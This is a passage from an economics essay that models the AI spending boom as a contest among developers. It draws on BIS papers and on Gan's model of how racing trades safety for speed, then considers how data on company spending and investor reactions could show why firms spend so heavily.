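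*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* also describes part of this spending as defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI developers. Such spending can make sense for each company and still earn a poor return, as in contest models.

### Over-investment by companies that only want profit

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by Phurich Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the AI boom as a contest of this kind. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a winner-take-most market. The prize is a share of the revenue from AI, and nobody knows in advance how productive the technology will be. Firms invest early to get a head start, and they finance this investment partly with debt and by taking stakes in one another.

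Each firm in the model counts revenue taken from rivals as a gain, although that revenue adds nothing to the industry's total. No firm wants to hurt its rivals. The earlier estimate that investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level comes from fitting this model to company accounts and disclosed deals. It rises to around three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer additional sales.

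Over-investment is spending above the level that would be best overall, while overdissipation is spending above the value of the prize. The earlier example of a growing prize, V(S) = 20√S with three rivals, shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that developers collect the whole value of the technology, so that their joint optimum is also the efficient level. The values of r in the table are chosen to produce over-investment of 1.5 and 3 times among profit-seekers, and are not estimates from the BIS model.

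| | Total spending | Prize | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Profit-seekers, r = 0.67 | 150 | 245 | 95 |
| Profit-seekers, r = 1.05 | 300 | 347 | 46 |
| Selection on relative success, r = 0.67 | 180 | 268 | 88 |
| Selection on relative success, r = 1.05 | 441 | 420 | −21 |

Profit-seekers who invest 1.5 times the efficient amount spend 61 percent of the prize and give up 5 percent of the profit they could have made together. They remain profitable even at three times the efficient amount. In the less decisive contest, selection on relative success would raise investment from 1.5 to 1.8 times the efficient amount, a difference too small to detect in companies' published accounts. The BIS estimates are therefore a good reason to expect waste, but they don't show that evolutionary selection is causing it.

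The way AI developers are financed makes the contest more intense and more fragile. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, chipmakers and large cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, and the developers commit to buying chips or computing from them for several years. A developer with such a partner can spend more than its own revenue allows. But if it fails, the partner loses both an investment and a customer, so the failure can spread. *The AI investment race* finds that the rush for a head start also makes a bust more likely, and that larger booms end in worse busts.

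The Annual Report uses the same model to show when the whole sector would lose money. It calculates the net surplus, which is revenue minus capital spending and the cost of servicing debt, for total commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the "AI delivers" scenario, companies receive all the revenue they expected. In "AI disappoints", the technology is half as productive, some partnerships break up, and companies in debt have to sell equipment cheaply. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and it can turn negative in adverse scenarios.

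Bad news can cause a negative surplus without overdissipation. In the table's second row, three developers spend 150 in total to compete for a prize of 245. If the prize turns out to be half as large, they lose about 28 between them. But if they had known from the start that this had a one-in-five chance of happening, the expected prize would still have been about 220, much more than the 150 they spent.

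The BIS compares the present boom with canal building in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. In each case, a real technological advance attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed. Either a contest among profit-seekers or excessive optimism among investors could have produced that pattern.

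### Racing on speed

Developers can sacrifice too much safety, as well as too much money, to get ahead. The economist Li Gan models the trade-off between safety and speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing to put into making models more capable. Reaching the end of the period sooner improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out everyone's stake.

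Racing developers finish in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that held them all to the same research share, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

Gan calculated only one of these two figures, the 69. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as judgments rather than estimates. Gan also assumes that the winner gets half of the total value at stake and that racing developers put half of their computing into research, then sets the sensitivity of the contest to the value that makes them choose that share.

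With these inputs, arriving one month sooner raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent. Since the prize is half of the total value, the better odds are worth 2.5 percent of what the developer expects to receive. Getting everything a month earlier is worth another 0.25 percent. The developer bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates, so it accepts about three times the sum of these gains, or 8.3 percent of added hazard for each month saved. Without the contest it would accept only 0.75 percent. (Hazard here is a running total of risk, and small amounts of it are close to probabilities.)

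The contest therefore causes most of the hurry in the model, but this is partly built in, because Gan sets the contest's strength to make up the difference between 0.75 percent and the assumed speed. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, compared with the common rule, depends on the method. It is over 90 percent if Gan removes the contest first and the sharing of danger second, and 65 percent when averaged over both orders. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

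In Gan's model, each developer races harder as more join. The calculation above gives an accepted hazard of 4.3 percent per month with two developers and 12.3 percent with four. In Tullock's contest, each profit-seeker spends less as the number of rivals grows. The results differ because each of Gan's developers bears a smaller part of the danger when there are more of them. This assumes that adding developers doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given research share. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

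*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Gan's summary of one result, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster once AGI arrives reverses at a certain cutoff.

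A spending total such as $730 billion is a poor guide to danger. In Tullock's contest, if everyone doubles their spending, nobody's chance of winning changes and the extra money is wasted. In a race to AGI, the same doubling changes when AGI arrives and may make the outcome safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some environments. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, companies may sincerely want industry-wide rules while investing billions, because common limits reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

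Both models assume that developers calculate what is best for themselves. Neither includes selection or uses spending data to estimate how strongly developers respond to one another.

### Four explanations of high spending

Companies might be spending heavily because they expect demand to grow, because they are seeking profit in a contest, because they overestimate the prize, or because selection favors those that finish ahead of their rivals. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about four kinds of event.

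| | A rival cuts spending | Returns disappoint | A rival's success becomes public | A rival leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | Little change, unless the cut reveals weak demand | Spending falls to what the new forecast supports | Spending rises if the success reveals strong demand | Others expand to serve its customers |
| Contest among profit-seekers | Little change between equals | Spending falls in proportion to the prize | Close rivals spend more, distant ones less | Total falls |
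| Over-optimism | Little change | Slow response, then a sudden one | Spending rises too much | Total falls, most of all if the keenest rival left |
| Selection on relative success | Others copy the cut only if the rival comes out ahead | Spending falls, but losses can continue | Others copy the leader's budget | Total stays the same |

The first column is the least helpful. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1. If one cuts its spending, the other barely reacts. Profit-seekers each spend 25, and if one cuts to 16, the other's best reply is 24. Rivals that want to finish ahead each spend 50, and if one cuts to 40, the other's best reply is 49.4. Rivals react more strongly in Gan's model, where the others partly slow down if one developer adopts the slower pace alone.

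The effect on the company that made the cut is more informative. When the profit-seeker cuts its spending from 25 to 16, its profit falls from 25 to 23. When the rival cuts from 50 to 40, its profit rises from zero to 4.4, although the other company earns 5.6 and stays ahead. So if an outside event forces a company to spend less and its profit then rises, it had been spending more than was in its own interest.

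Over-optimism leads to the same spending. If two profit-seekers believe the prize is 200 when it is really 100, each spends 50, the same amount as two rivals that want to finish ahead. The optimists expected to earn 50 each and are surprised to earn nothing, while rivals selected for their lead might have forecast their results correctly and spent the money anyway. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would need to see what the companies' boards believed when they approved the budgets.

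**When returns disappoint**, both profit-seekers and rivals selected on relative success cut their spending, but only the profit-seekers still make money. Suppose the prize falls from 100 to 80. Profit-seekers cut their spending from 25 to 20 each and still earn 20 each. Rivals selected on relative success start at 50 each and now lose 10 each. If one cuts to 40, it loses 4.4 while the other loses 5.6, so selection favors the cut. If it cuts to 25 instead, it earns 1.7 but the other earns 3.3, so selection works against the cut. Spending settles at 40 each, where neither earns anything. In a more decisive contest, both would keep losing money for as long as someone funded them.

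When a rival succeeds publicly, a profit-seeker may conclude that the prize is larger than expected, or that the rival is now too far ahead to catch. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds the same ambiguity in a model where developers cut corners on safety to win. They cut more corners if they learn they are close, and compete less if they learn they are far apart. Publishing the discovery behind the success has a different effect. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

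A change in the number of rivals separates the explanations best, because a rival's departure lowers total spending among profit-seekers but not under selection on relative success. The number also matters if companies are optimists who form their own estimates of the prize, since the highest of five estimates is likely to be further above the truth than the highest of two. With more rivals, the most optimistic company, which is also likely to spend the most, should therefore overestimate the prize by more.

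### What existing data can test

Fitzgerald's figures include a $5 billion cut to Microsoft's 2026 spending plan, which Microsoft made because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it had decided to invest less. This is close to a natural experiment, but the cut is less than 1 percent of what the four companies plan to spend. Meta raised the lower end of its plan in the same round of earnings reports, but nothing suggests that it was responding to Microsoft's cut.

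All four companies had already raised their plans between January and July, by at least $80 billion in total. Imitation could explain these increases, but the companies could also have seen the same growth in demand or made the same mistake about it. A better test of imitation would be whether a company revises its plan after a rival's unexpected announcement, controlling for growth in the company's own orders. Each company reports only four times a year, so the test would have few observations.

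Investors' reactions offer some evidence that they don't judge companies only by which one is ahead. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, describes Meta's results as strong at first glance, but the company's shares fell after its free cash flow turned negative. Alphabet's cloud business grew more than twice as fast as either of its two main rivals', yet its shares fell 12.6 percent in their worst day since the company went public. Investors responded well to Microsoft, which had positive free cash flow and faster cloud growth than expected.

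This is some evidence against selection on relative success among the largest companies, at least in October 2026. But Alphabet's advertising revenue had also fallen short of forecasts, and a European fine of $5.2 billion had reduced its cash. A lower share price also doesn't remove a spending rule, since the companies can still borrow. Amazon expects to spend considerably more in 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic provide a small test of how a developer's spending changes after a rival succeeds. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* made the change public. OpenAI's adjusted costs rose from about $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, when Anthropic's were about $14.4 billion. To match its more successful rival's budget, OpenAI would have had to cut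 its own by about 14 percent from the second quarter.

One quarter is too short to rule out copying, since computing contracts last for years and OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. OpenAI had also cut the prices of two of its latest models, but The Next Web links the cuts to business customers moving work to cheaper Chinese models, not to Anthropic's success. The figures do show that a developer can lead without spending the most. If rivals compare profits as well as revenue, Anthropic's example should encourage restraint.

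The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic show that investors expect rapid growth, but not whether that forecast is realistic or inflated. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market debut. These valuations are about 31 and 21 times the companies' annualized third-quarter revenue, respectively.

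Lenders seem more cautious than shareholders. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) found that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. Shareholders may be too optimistic, but the gap could also arise because they can gain more than lenders. If AI is an enormous success, lenders receive only the agreed interest and shareholders receive the rest. Because the technology is very uncertain, even realistic investors would therefore pay high prices for shares and demand extra interest on loans.

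Signed orders look like better evidence of real demand than prices do. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come, 73 percent more than a year earlier. The circular deals described by the BIS complicate this, because some of a seller's orders may come from developers it finances. An analyst would have to identify which orders come from users who pay with their own revenue, but the BIS notes that companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly.

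The sharpest test would be a major developer leaving the race, and none has done so recently. SpaceX made the opposite change by becoming a large spender, but demand rose rapidly at the same time, which would have increased spending under every explanation. If a leading developer merges with another or gives up, new commitments by those that remain will show any response sooner than their current spending, which follows contracts they have already signed.
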